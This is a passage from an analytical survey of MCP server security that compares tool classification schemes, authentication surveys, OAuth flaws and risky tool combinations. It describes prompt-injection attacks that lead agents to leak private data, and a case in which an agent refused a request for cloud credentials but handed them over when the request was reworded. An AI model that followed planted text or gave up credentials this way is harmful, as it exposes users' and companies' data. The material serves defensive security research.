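- Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending a message or making a payment.

Each group has subtypes. Action has seven, among them computer use (controlling a mouse or browser), software extensions such as calendars, and code execution.

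Stein also labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server connects to one defined environment, such as a single company's payment system, while a general-purpose server gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the whole web or any file on a computer. Each tool inherits its server's label.

Stein assessed the stakes of the work by matching tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET has a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation, based on workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation or money. Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes and scores above 75 as high. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, and the number of servers able to handle payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578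 in February 2026.

To check the labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on direct impact 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.7. When a person and the model agreed on direct impact, they also agreed on the subtype 85% of the time, so they agreed on the full label about 69% of the time. Agreement on generality was 72%, with a kappa of 0.3. The three-way classification of direct impact is therefore fairly reliable, but counting code execution requires the subtype, which is less so.

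Of the published tools, 50.6% were for perception, 13.4% for reasoning and 36.0% for action. Stein's best-known result is about use instead. The action share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The institute's summary of Stein gives the starting figure as 24%.)

Stein measures use by downloads from two package registries, npm and PyPI, and could match download counts to only 3,854 of the servers. Each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If the support company published its server as a package, each download would count as two uses of action tools (`write_file` and `run_script`) and three uses of perception tools, even if nobody ran a script.

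On npm, 13 servers account for 79.3% of all downloads, so the rise could largely reflect the popularity of a few packages. Stein attributes much of the rise to general-purpose tools for controlling browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

The tool lists aren't historical either. For servers created before October 2025, Stein used the README as it stood on 1 October 2025. If a server started with read-only tools and added a write tool in summer 2025, its 2024 downloads still count partly as action. The trend therefore reflects changes in which servers developers download and leaves out existing servers gaining more powerful tools. I would be surprised if its direction were wrong, but I trust the exact percentages less.

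### Functions in the source code

In July 2025, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They ignored what developers wrote about their tools and looked at what the code calls. They downloaded 2,562 projects from the MCP Market directory, parsed the code and compared its function calls with a list of sensitive functions in four groups:

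| Group | Examples | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | opening a connection, looking up a web address | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | starting another program, changing environment settings | 1,237 | 48% |
| File | opening, reading or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | allocating memory, loading a compiled library | 25 | 1% |

System functions include much more than arbitrary code execution, so finding them in nearly half the servers doesn't necessarily contradict Beek. A server that runs the fixed command `git status` counts because it starts another program, even though nobody can make it run anything else. Reading system configuration can also count. And because the scan covers all of a project's code, it can count sensitive calls that no tool can reach.

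Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular projects use dangerous functions more aggressively, since projects with 0 to 10 GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other band. This conclusion appears to be mistaken, because the totals for the star bands add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers. The table must therefore count servers instead of calls, and the lowest band has the highest total because it contains the most projects.

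The finding reverses when the counts are divided by the number of servers in each star band. System functions appear in 45% of servers with 0 to 10 stars, 47% of those with 11 to 100, 68% of those with 101 to 1,000, and 43 of the 47 servers with 1,001 to 10,000. This may not mean that popular projects are more dangerous, since they tend to have more code and so more places for such a call to appear. But the data don't support the idea that popular servers avoid these functions.

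### Five tools under three schemes

The support server's tools fit the three schemes roughly as follows. The last column assumes the manuals are files on the server's own disk.

| Tool | Beek | Stein | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | Read-only search | Perception | File |
| `fetch_url` | HTTP requests | Perception | Network |
| `write_file` | Filesystem access | Action (code execution) | File |
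| `query_customers` | Database queries | Perception | Network, or nothing |
| `run_script` | Process execution | Action (code execution) | System |

The strangest entry is `write_file`, which saves a text file but is in the same subtype as a tool that runs any script, because Stein's instructions to the model list file operations under code execution. Beek's scheme and the code-based scheme separate these tools. But the code-based scheme groups `write_file` with `search_docs` because both open files, although `write_file` changes the shared folder and `search_docs` only reads manuals.

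Stein's perception group contains `query_customers`, which can reveal private data, and `fetch_url`, which can send data out as well as bring it in. The "perception" label doesn't cover sending data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping tools according to the role they could play in an attack. It found at least one relevant tool on 370 of 1,360 servers.

The code-based scheme has no database group. The scan can detect `query_customers` if it opens a network connection itself, but may find nothing if a database library makes the connection. The tool that holds the most sensitive data could therefore get no label.

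The model gives the whole server one generality label, so any label will be wrong for some of the tools. `run_script` and `fetch_url` suggest a general-purpose label, but `query_customers` reaches only one internal database. The stakes score has a similar weakness because it is set by occupation. `run_script` would probably get the medium score of a systems administrator, whether it runs on a test laptop or on the machine that holds the customer records.

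The schemes suit different purposes. Beek's classes are useful for assessing what an attacker could do with a tool, and Stein's are useful for assessing whether agents have started to change things as well as read them. The code-based groups are useful mainly for finding servers that need a closer look.

### What names, descriptions, code and behaviour leave out

The schemes also differ in the evidence they use. The easiest evidence to collect is the tool's name. Censys sorted the services it found on the internet by matching tool names against a large set of text patterns, but more than half of the 12,520 services fitted none of its categories. A name like `run_command` is a strong hint, but a tool called `process_request` could do almost anything. A matching name also doesn't prove that the tool works.

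Descriptions and schemas add detail, including the kind of input each tool accepts. Beek rates an unrestricted web address or file path as high risk, a free-text query as medium, and a choice from a fixed list as low. By this standard, `search_docs` and `query_customers` both rate as medium because they accept free text, even though `query_customers` reaches far more sensitive data. The list also omits script text, which is the most dangerous input on the support server.

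Descriptions can also be wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them. They prompted the model once to check whether the two matched and once to check whether they conflicted, then had it resolve any disagreement between its answers. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of cases. One of their illustrations is a weather tool that also stores the user's search history and reports each query to an analytics service.

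The most common problem was overclaiming, where a description lists a capability the code doesn't have. A survey based on descriptions may therefore overcount capabilities overall and still miss the hidden side effects that matter most for security.

Developers can also label their own tools through MCP's annotations, which include hints for whether a tool only reads data and whether it can destroy anything. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry, of which 74.0% had annotations. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) from popular GitHub servers. A single large publisher strongly influences the registry figures, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a survey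 that relied on annotations would depend on developers' assessments of their own tools.

Source code shows what a tool can do, including effects that its description omits. A researcher can read the code of `write_file` and see whether it overwrites existing files. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) uses source code to identify destructive tools, meaning those with effects outside the conversation that are hard to undo. However, code doesn't show how an operator has configured a particular server, and hosted services often keep their code private. Automated scans also miss some vulnerabilities. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. One, written in JavaScript, passed its input to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. It got a risk score of 0.0 from the code scan and 65.3 when it ran in a sandbox,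 an isolated environment for testing.

Watching a server run gives the most direct evidence, but only for the inputs the tester tries. A tool that uploads files only when it finds a password file would look harmless on an empty test machine. The server also has to start, so this method has the same selection problem as Beek's second step.

### How rare is code execution?

Later studies give numbers that can be used to test Beek's claim, but they count different things. Suppose nine of ten servers have a single lookup tool each, and the tenth has `run_script` and ten lookup tools. Each lookup tool calls one sensitive function, while `run_script` calls six, including ones that start, stop and check on programs. Code execution is then on 10% of the servers, but it makes up 5% of the tools and 24% of the sensitive function calls.

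All three percentages are correct. The share of servers is the relevant one for estimating how many servers would let an attacker run commands. The share of tools describes what developers build, and the share of calls depends heavily on how developers write their code.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues provide a count of calls in *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* (2026). They took a random 200 of 1,609 servers with more than 20 GitHub stars, traced the calls that each tool could reach, and used a language model and manual checks to pick out the sensitive ones. Here are their results beside the other counts:

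| Source | What it counts | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | services with tool names that suggest system control | 12,520 open internet services | 5.5% |
| Padilla | servers rated critical, mainly for shell access without a login | 464 live servers on 21 July 2026 | 8.8% |
| Li and colleagues | servers with any system function in their code | 2,562 listed servers | 48% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | tools described as running terminal commands | 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers | 5.0% |
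| Zhang and colleagues | calls that run commands or use local files | 8,148 sensitive calls on 200 servers | 11.1% |

The two highest figures come from the broadest definitions. Zhang and colleagues' class includes reading and deleting local files, so `write_file` would count toward it. Their total also depends heavily on Amazon's server, which has over 400 tools and makes more than 2,000 of the 8,148 calls, or about a quarter.

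The lowest figures also have limitations. Shi, Fu and colleagues gave each tool one main function, so their 5.0% leaves out tools that run commands only as a side feature. That 5.0% is about 93 tools, which could be on a few of the 100 servers or on most of them. The Censys figure falls to about 0.7% if it includes only the roughly 90 services with names as plain as `run_command` or `shell_exec`. That is probably too strict, since developers can give a shell tool any name.

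Tools that openly offer to run commands therefore seem to be a minority, probably between one in twenty and one in ten by most of these measures. This fits Beek's "rare" reasonably well, but "least common" is less well supported. Terminal execution was the smallest of six classes for Shi, Fu and colleagues, but command execution came third of seven for Zhang and colleagues, ahead of changing remote data and managing cloud services. In the Censys data, system control was the second-largest subcategory, after direct access to databases. The order depends on how finely each study divides the other classes.

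Even a small share can matter, since 5.5% on the Censys figures is 687 services that a stranger could reach. A category's share of published tools can also understate how much people install it. General-purpose tools, many of which run commands or control a computer, make up 14.3% of the tools in Stein's collection but 45.4% of the downloads.

### Two reports of 687

Padilla also reports the number 687, but this is not independent support for Censys's figure. Censys counted services, while Padilla looked across all 640 confirmed servers and counted the separate tools that can run shell commands. One server can have several such tools, so there is no reason for the two totals to match.

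The match could be a coincidence, since reports with this many figures will sometimes share one. But the studies aren't fully separate, because Padilla used Censys as one source of candidate addresses and cites its data for the size of the MCP population. The number could have passed from one report to the other by mistake, though nothing in either report shows that it did.

Padilla's other figures don't settle the question. An average of more than one shell tool per server seems high, because only about a tenth of the servers were rated critical, the rating Padilla associates with open shell access. The three runs that recorded this rating found at most 93 different critical servers, so if all 687 tools were on those servers, they would average more than seven each. That is possible, since a server built for security testing or remote control might offer a dozen ways to run commands, but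 Padilla doesn't report how many shell tools each server had.

A list of the 687 tools and their servers would resolve this quickly. Without that list, the Censys figure is safer to use because Censys published the search patterns behind it. Padilla's figure shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

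## Who can call the tools

Each scheme described above puts the support server's `run_script` in the same class whether the server runs over stdio on a laptop or on the public internet without a login. But in the second case, a stranger can take over the machine without finding a bug, stealing a password or fooling an AI model.

A server that requires no login can also expose the systems behind it. Many servers hold credentials, such as a database password or a key for a paid service. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, calls some of these servers "privileged proxies" for this reason. When `query_customers` runs, the support server logs in to the database with its usual password, so the database can't distinguish a stranger's request from an employee's. The attack causes no failed logins, so nothing sets off an alarm.

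### Four kinds of access

| State | What the server checks | What a stranger needs to run `run_script` |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | nothing | the server's address |
| Fixed token or key | whether the request contains a secret string | a copy of the string |
| OAuth login | whether the request carries a token that a user got by logging in | a user's token, or a way to trick a user into granting one |
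| Local server over stdio | nothing, because only the program that starts it can talk to it | a way to run programs on the user's machine, or to mislead the user's assistant |

The first and last states both lack a login, but only the first is open to strangers. A survey that searches source code for login checks could easily confuse the two. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells stdio servers not to use its login scheme and to take any credentials they need from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

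A fixed token keeps strangers out only if it stays secret and is hard to guess. Among the servers for which Padilla filed security advisories, fixed tokens were often predictable or empty. A fixed token also doesn't identify who is using it, so if ten employees share one, the server can't distinguish between them. An employee who leaves the company can keep using the token until an administrator changes it.

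### How an OAuth login works

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account on another service without handing over the password. For an employee who connects an assistant to the support server, it works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server, which handles logins.
2. The client gets an ID from the authorization server, which also learns the return address for login results.
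3. The client opens a browser, where the employee logs in and approves the connection.
4. The authorization server sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

With a protection called PKCE, someone who intercepts only the code on its way back can't use it. The client sends a value derived from a random secret in step 3 and has to produce the secret itself in step 5. Tokens can also carry limits, called scopes, so the support company could issue one that allows searching documents but not running scripts.

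Step 2 is harder for MCP than for most websites. A developer normally registers a program by hand with each service it will use, but the makers of an AI application can't know in advance which servers people will add. Dynamic client registration lets the client register itself with an automatic request instead.

An attacker can send the same request. If the authorization server accepts any return address, the attacker can register a fake client whose return address is the attacker's website, then send an employee a login link. The employee logs in on the genuine page, but the server sends the authorization code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and chose the secret.

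### What the specification has required since 2024

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) left authentication out of the core and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. The March 2025 revision added OAuth and recommended dynamic registration. The June 2025 revision required clients to name the server that each token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another one.

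In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) began to favour Client ID Metadata Documents as the way for clients to identify themselves, and it changed dynamic registration from recommended to optional. Under the new method, a client's ID is a web address, and the page at that address describes the client. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, trust comes from the client's domain. An attacker can still publish such a page, but only on a domain the attacker controls.

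The July 2026 revision went further and deprecated dynamic registration. The feature still works, and Model Context Protocol (MCP) policy requires at least twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal. Clients must also check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response names one, and must not reuse one server's credentials with another. The check addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses two authorization servers. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the danger is greater in MCP because a single client often connects to many servers.

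Authorization has been optional in every revision of the standard. Zhou and colleagues write that OAuth became mandatory in March 2025, but authorization is optional in the text of that revision. The detailed rules apply only to developers who choose to support authorization. An open server therefore doesn't violate the standard, and a scan can't show whether its owner left it open deliberately or by mistake.

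In *It's 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, João Cruz of the security company Bitsight suggests that developers easily skip an optional login when they turn a demonstration into a real service. Padilla blames the defaults, since the quickest way to set up an MCP server on a network leaves it open, and wants the development kits to turn OAuth on by default. This seems the more promising remedy, because it would also reach developers who never read the specification.

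It is unclear how many servers follow the newer rules. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the November 2024 protocol version. But in the older handshake, a server must reply with the version the client requests if it supports that version. Wiz doesn't say which version its scanner requested. If it was the oldest, up-to-date servers that still supported it would have looked old too. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (January 2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November 2025 one.

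MCP authorization also assumes that a person with a browser can log in, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated in November 2026. An agent that runs every night on a company's cloud account has nobody to log in for it, so existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. The maintainers have made agent identity a priority, and the next revision is due on 30 March 2027. A separate extension for companies, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, became stable in 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, it lets an organisation grant its staff access to servers centrally, through the system that already manages their accounts.

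### Four in ten live servers asked for nothing

Of the 7,973 live network servers that Zhou and colleagues counted, 3,233 (40.55%) needed no credential, 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Theirs is the largest count to separate these three kinds of access.

The 40.55% figure for servers that need no login could be slightly too low. The team later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand and found that 32 needed no login. If the same share of all 2,428 OAuth servers were open, that would add about 70 servers, or one percentage point.

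It could also be too high, because some of the 20,742 candidates that failed the handshake check may have been well-protected servers that refused the first message with a plain web error. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many servers they excluded this way, and the effect could be much larger than one point.

### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. They needed servers that would let their test client register automatically, because registering by hand with each one would have taken too long. Most of the OAuth servers dropped out before testing began:

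| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (all OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| Advertised no dynamic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Repeated another entry | 387 | 731 |
| Needed no login | 32 | 699 |
| Advertised dynamic registration but didn't support it | 50 | 649 |
| Failed to connect or to run | 207 | 442 |
| Blocked outsiders through company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Completed the login step without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

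All 119 remaining servers had at least one flaw. The team's program raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. They sorted the flaws into nine types, of which these were the most common:

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Lets a client skip or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the login result will go | 72 |
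| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |

The counts for the nine types add up to 335 instead of 325, so at least one published figure is slightly wrong. This doesn't affect the overall pattern.

The selection limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers chose all 119 servers because they supported dynamic registration, which is where the most common flaw occurs. The 1,310 servers that didn't advertise the feature are unlikely to have that flaw. The 316 servers behind company access controls may also have more careful owners than the servers that let an outside tester in. The study shows only that at least 119 of 2,428 OAuth servers, or 4.9%, had a flaw. The true share is probably far higher, but we can't tell how much higher from this data.

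Ordinary OAuth services have also produced a result close to 100%. OAuch, an earlier study cited by Zhou and colleagues, found at least one unaddressed threat in 97 of 100 such services. In that study, attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the services that supported it, compared with 68% of the 119 MCP servers. MCP servers may well be worse, but much of the problem is that OAuth is difficult to implement.

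The flaws also vary in how much an attacker can do with them. One server, which gave AI coding tools access to an application's error reports, let an anonymous tester register a client with any return address. An attacker who persuaded a user to follow a link and approve the login could have taken over that user's session. Another server, which edits documents and projects, accepted a changed return address and let the attacker leave out PKCE. Together, these two flaws meant a stolen code was enough to get a token. Failing to show the return address is less serious alone, since it mainly makes another trick harder to notice.

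A third case involved delegated login, in which the MCP server sends the user to another service, such as Notion, to log in. Of the 119 servers, 81 did this, and 40 of those kept the final return address inside data that passes through the user's browser. Seven accepted the data after the testers had altered it. One of these servers managed database projects, and an attacker could have used the flaw to redirect a victim's login code.

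These attacks all require a victim to follow a link and log in, whereas an attacker can use an open server without involving anyone else. Adding the 119 flawed servers to the 3,233 open ones would therefore combine two very different levels of exposure. The testers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

### Why published rates run from 23% to 100%

Other surveys report very different shares of unprotected servers. The highest comes from Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, a study by the security company Knostic. Goldberg's team found 1,862 MCP servers through the Shodan index, checked 119 by hand, and got a list of tools from every one without a login. (This 119 has nothing to do with the 119 OAuth servers.) Here is how the main figures compare:

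| Source | Servers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla, run of 21 July 2026 | 464 | let a caller use tools with no credential | 22.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | need no credential | 40.55% |
| Wiz | number not given | return real data to an anonymous tool call | about 42% |
| Wiz | number not given | list all their tools to an anonymous caller | about 70% |
| Padilla, audited servers | 414 | have no OAuth | 91.8% |
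| Goldberg | 119 | list their tools without a login | 100% |

Padilla's 91.8% (380 of 414 servers) is the easiest figure to misread because it includes servers protected by a fixed token or key, although Padilla's discussion section calls all 380 "unauthenticated". Counting the same way would raise Zhou and colleagues' figure to 69.55%, the share of their servers that were open or used fixed credentials. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla selected servers. The scanner confirmed a server only if it completed a handshake with an anonymous caller, so the audit excluded servers that rejected anonymous callers at that stage.

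Padilla's count of 106 open servers out of 464 is closer to what most readers would take "no authentication" to mean, but it was recorded in only one of the four runs. The share is also well below the one Zhou and colleagues report, even though Padilla's sample leans towards open servers. It may be lower because Padilla counted servers that let a caller use a tool without a credential, and some servers complete the handshake with anyone but require a login to use a tool. However, Padilla also states that all testing was on servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with 106 of 464 unless the statement refers only to the handshake.

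Goldberg's result was close to guaranteed, because the Shodan search looked for servers that had answered a handshake without a login, and such servers will often list their tools as well. The team deliberately never called a tool, so the result doesn't show that a stranger could run anything. Cruz's survey also looked only for open servers. It found roughly 1,000 that listed all their tools without authorization, but there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

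A server can have separate rules for listing its tools and for calling them. The support server could show its five tools to anyone and still refuse to run `query_customers` without a login. An attacker would learn what the company has connected, which helps in planning an attack, but would get no records. Wiz found that about 70% of exposed servers gave their full list to an anonymous caller and about 42% returned real data from a call. Roughly four in ten of the servers with open lists therefore seem to have stopped the caller after the listing. The 42% figure is a poor measure of harm, since a page of public documentation also counts as real data.

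Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% is the best available estimate of the share of live servers that require no credential, because they give a total and separate all three kinds of access. There is less evidence on how many servers would run a tool for a stranger, but it suggests somewhere between a quarter and two fifths.

### Servers that are open on purpose

Some owners want strangers to call their tools. If the support company's manuals are already on its website, a public server that offers only `search_docs` reveals nothing new, and a login would only inconvenience customers. Cruz found a few servers like this, which let AI applications read a product's public documentation. Wiz also notes that many servers allow anonymous access by design. Every survey in the table above that counts servers without a login would count these as unprotected.

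A public server still needs some limits. If its search uses a paid service, a stranger can run up the bill or send so many requests that the provider blocks the company's key, as Cruz points out. The bigger danger is that a developer later adds a second tool, such as `query_customers`, to a server that started with public manuals. The open access then covers the customer records too. Keeping the two tools on separate servers or requiring a login for each sensitive tool would prevent this.

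Zhou and colleagues found the customer-management system described earlier, which exposed more than 5,000 records, in a random selection of the open servers, most of which were tests or demonstrations. They don't report how many servers they inspected, so the case shows that serious exposures exist but can't be used to estimate how many. Finding one such system among 20 inspected servers would imply about 160 among all 3,233 open servers, while finding one among 500 would imply six or seven.

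Test servers can also be dangerous. A demonstration server with an open `run_script` may hold no customer data, but a stranger could still use the machine to attack others or look for passwords stored on it. On a few servers, Wiz's researchers got a tool to contact the cloud provider's internal credential service and received temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.

Wiz's study is the best evidence that the problem reaches beyond hobby projects. Wiz found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all environments, exposed at least one server to the internet. About 10% of the exposed servers led to a sensitive system. These shares are rounded, and Wiz doesn't report the number of environments or servers. The environments probably belong to its own customers, who may differ from other companies.

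Some of the open servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies, though Wiz doesn't say how many. Across all the companies it examined, one server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that contained security cases and passwords. A third listed every known weakness in an organisation's software, down to the file and line. Servers that could change or delete records were the second most common problem, after access to sensitive data. To avoid causing damage, Wiz didn't call the tools that make those changes, so it couldn't confirm that they all worked.

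In one case the only check on callers was an AI model. The server passed each request to an agent that could run commands on the company's systems. The agent refused when a researcher asked for the cloud credentials directly, but returned them when the researcher asked it to validate the account's role by fetching the same information.

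## What tools can do in combination

Suppose the support company replaces `run_script` with the safer tool suggested earlier, which runs only three approved scripts, and keeps those scripts in the shared folder. A caller can still run any code they like by overwriting an approved script with `write_file` and then running it. A survey that rated each tool separately would miss this problem, because it would record one tool that only writes files and another that is tightly restricted.

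Zha and colleagues found this problem in a real server. One of its tools ran commands and rejected any whose text looked dangerous, but it didn't check the contents of files the commands would run. Another of the server's tools could write files.

Programs that analyse code usually look for such problems by tracing how data moves when one function calls another. These two tools never call each other. The model or its user decides to call one and then the other, and the only connection between them is a file on disk. In other cases the connection could be a database record, browser state or the conversation text. No source file contains this connection, so a researcher has to infer it from what each tool reads and changes.

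The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of tools. The support server's five tools can form 20 ordered pairs, and 200 sequences of two to four different tools. If an employee connects a second server with ten tools, the number of ordered pairs rises to 210, of which 100 combine tools from both servers. Most of the 210 pairs are harmless, but neither server's developer can check the 100 that involve both servers.

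### Untrusted text, valuable access and a way to do harm

The best-known description of a dangerous combination comes from the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
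- a way to communicate with the outside world.

With all three in place, a prompt injection can make the agent fetch private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this attack, and notes that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the agent's means of sending data out. Nobody can do that for a user who combines tools from several developers, which MCP encourages people to do.

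One tool can also supply more than one of the three parts. An email tool gives access to private messages and lets anyone who knows the address send text to the model.

The security company Invariant Labs used the term "toxic agent flow" for a harmful sequence of tool calls triggered by planted text. In its example, which used GitHub's official MCP server, an attacker posts an issue (a comment or bug report) on someone's public project. When the owner asks an agent to look through the open issues, the planted text can lead it to read the owner's private projects and publish what it finds.

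Invariant Labs, by then part of the security company Snyk, followed this with a method for finding such flows in advance. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a program that reads an agent's configuration and draws a graph of every order in which the agent could use its tools. The program labels each tool by how far it can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could leak that data, then scores the dangerous sequences.

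Meta advises in its "Agents Rule of Two" that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than the third part of the pattern, so it also covers a script that deletes the shared folder, which does harm even though no data leave the company.

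MCP's maintainers have taken up the idea too. In a March 2026 post about tool annotations, they argued that reviewing proposed labels one at a time makes it easy to overlook how the labels interact, and that these interactions determine how risky a tool is in a given session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Proposals to label trusted sources and secret data were still under discussion at the time.

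### The pattern on the support server

The support server's original five tools supply the three parts as follows:

| Tool | Brings in outside text | Reaches something valuable | Changes something or sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | no, if only staff write the manuals | no | no |
| `fetch_url` | yes | no | yes, through the web address |
| `write_file` | no | no | yes, it changes the shared folder |
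| `query_customers` | yes, if customers type in their own details | yes | no |
| `run_script` | yes | yes | yes |

`run_script` can do everything in the table because a script can download a page, read a file or send data. If the company removes it, `fetch_url` and `query_customers` together still have all three parts of the pattern. If the company also removes `fetch_url`, the model can still read a customer record that contains planted text and copy other records into the shared folder. The amount of harm depends on who can open the folder, which the list of tools doesn't show.

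The company could instead leave out `run_script` and set up two assistants, one that can read the web and one that can look up customers. Neither would have the whole pattern, as long as they don't share a conversation or a folder. The server would still offer the same tools, so someone surveying servers couldn't tell this arrangement from the riskier one.

### Two servers out of 1,360

The largest count of servers with all three parts is in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, which covers 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. Its three roles are close to Willison's: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. A language model assigned roles from each tool's description and input schema, and three reviewers checked the assignments. After this check, 5,666 tools seemed to have at least one role.

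The researchers then had Cursor, an AI code editor, call each of these tools, and they checked the logs to see whether the tool did what its description suggested. Only 1,062 passed, or 8.7% of all tools.

| Role | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The count of only two servers that could complete the attack alone is probably much too low. The collection includes 71 command-execution servers, and *Parasites in the Toolchain* explains how a tool that runs any command can fill all three roles. Some of the 71 must restrict their commands, but it would be surprising if nearly all did. The live check also excluded tools that the researchers couldn't get to work, and about 30% of the servers needed account credentials that were hard to obtain. The true share of tools with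 at least one role could be anywhere between the 8.7% that passed the live check and the 46% that looked relevant on paper.

Even these low counts show how much combinations matter. If someone picked servers at random from this collection, about 1% of three-server sets and 21% of ten-server sets would cover all three roles, compared with 0.15% of single servers. (The published overlaps between roles add up to 368 servers instead of 370, which makes no visible difference to the result.)

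An attack can fail even when all the tools it needs are present. *Parasites in the Toolchain* also staged attacks on ten combinations of popular tools, nine of which drew on more than one server, with Cursor set to run every call without approval. Private data leaked at least once in nine of the ten combinations, but in only 36 of the 100 runs. The combination that always failed joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a record-collection site. The researchers suggest that planted text can't easily lead a model through tools that have little to do with each other.

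Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. In a second test of one combination, which used four models from 2025, every attack on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in more than two thirds of runs.

Two other studies cover related problems but don't measure what tools can do in combination. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examined 15,452 servers, many more than *Parasites in the Toolchain*, for unsafe movements of data within a single server's code, such as outside text that reaches the model unfiltered. It confirmed 118 of these in 87 servers (0.6%). *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) uses the term "exploit chains", but it counts kinds of weakness that occur together. Weaknesses in how servers handle data occurred alongside weaknesses in the protocol layer in 88% of cases, which doesn't show that anything passes from one tool to another.

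### Where Pynt's 92% comes from

The most widely quoted figures on combinations come from the security company Pynt (2025). In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, its chief scientist, Yosef, examined 281 popular MCP setups from public documentation and well-known agent frameworks. Pynt reported that 72% of the servers had a sensitive capability, 13% took input from an untrusted source, and 9% did both. It rated the servers with both traits as high risk. "Sensitive" is a broad term here because it includes basic file operations.

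Pynt then said that the risk rises to 36% with two servers, 52% with three and 92% with ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, gives 71% for five servers and notes that Yosef didn't disclose the formula.

The simplest way to check these numbers is to assume that people choose servers at random. Of the 281 servers, 28% have no sensitive capability, 87% take no untrusted input and 24% have neither trait. For a set of *n* servers, the chance that the set contains both traits, on the same server or on different ones, is:

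1 − 0.28ⁿ − 0.87ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

The last term adds back the sets with neither trait, which were subtracted twice. With three servers the result is 1 − 0.022 − 0.659 + 0.014, or about 33%, and with ten it is about 75%. Both are well below Pynt's figures.

For 52% of three-server sets to contain a server that takes untrusted input, people would have to install such servers more often than their share of the 281 suggests. If 13% of the servers in these sets take untrusted input, at most 39% of the sets can contain one, even if no set contains two. People may not choose servers at random, and someone who installs a web reader may be especially likely to install a file tool too, but this alone can't produce 52%.

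A confusion between overlapping and separate groups fits much better. Suppose that 72% of servers had *only* a sensitive capability, 13% had *only* untrusted input, and another 9% had both. Then 81% would have the first trait and 22% the second, and the formula would be 1 − 0.19ⁿ − 0.78ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ. This gives all of Pynt's figures to the nearest percentage point:

| Servers in the set | Pynt's figure | Calculated with overlapping groups | Calculated with separate groups |
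|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

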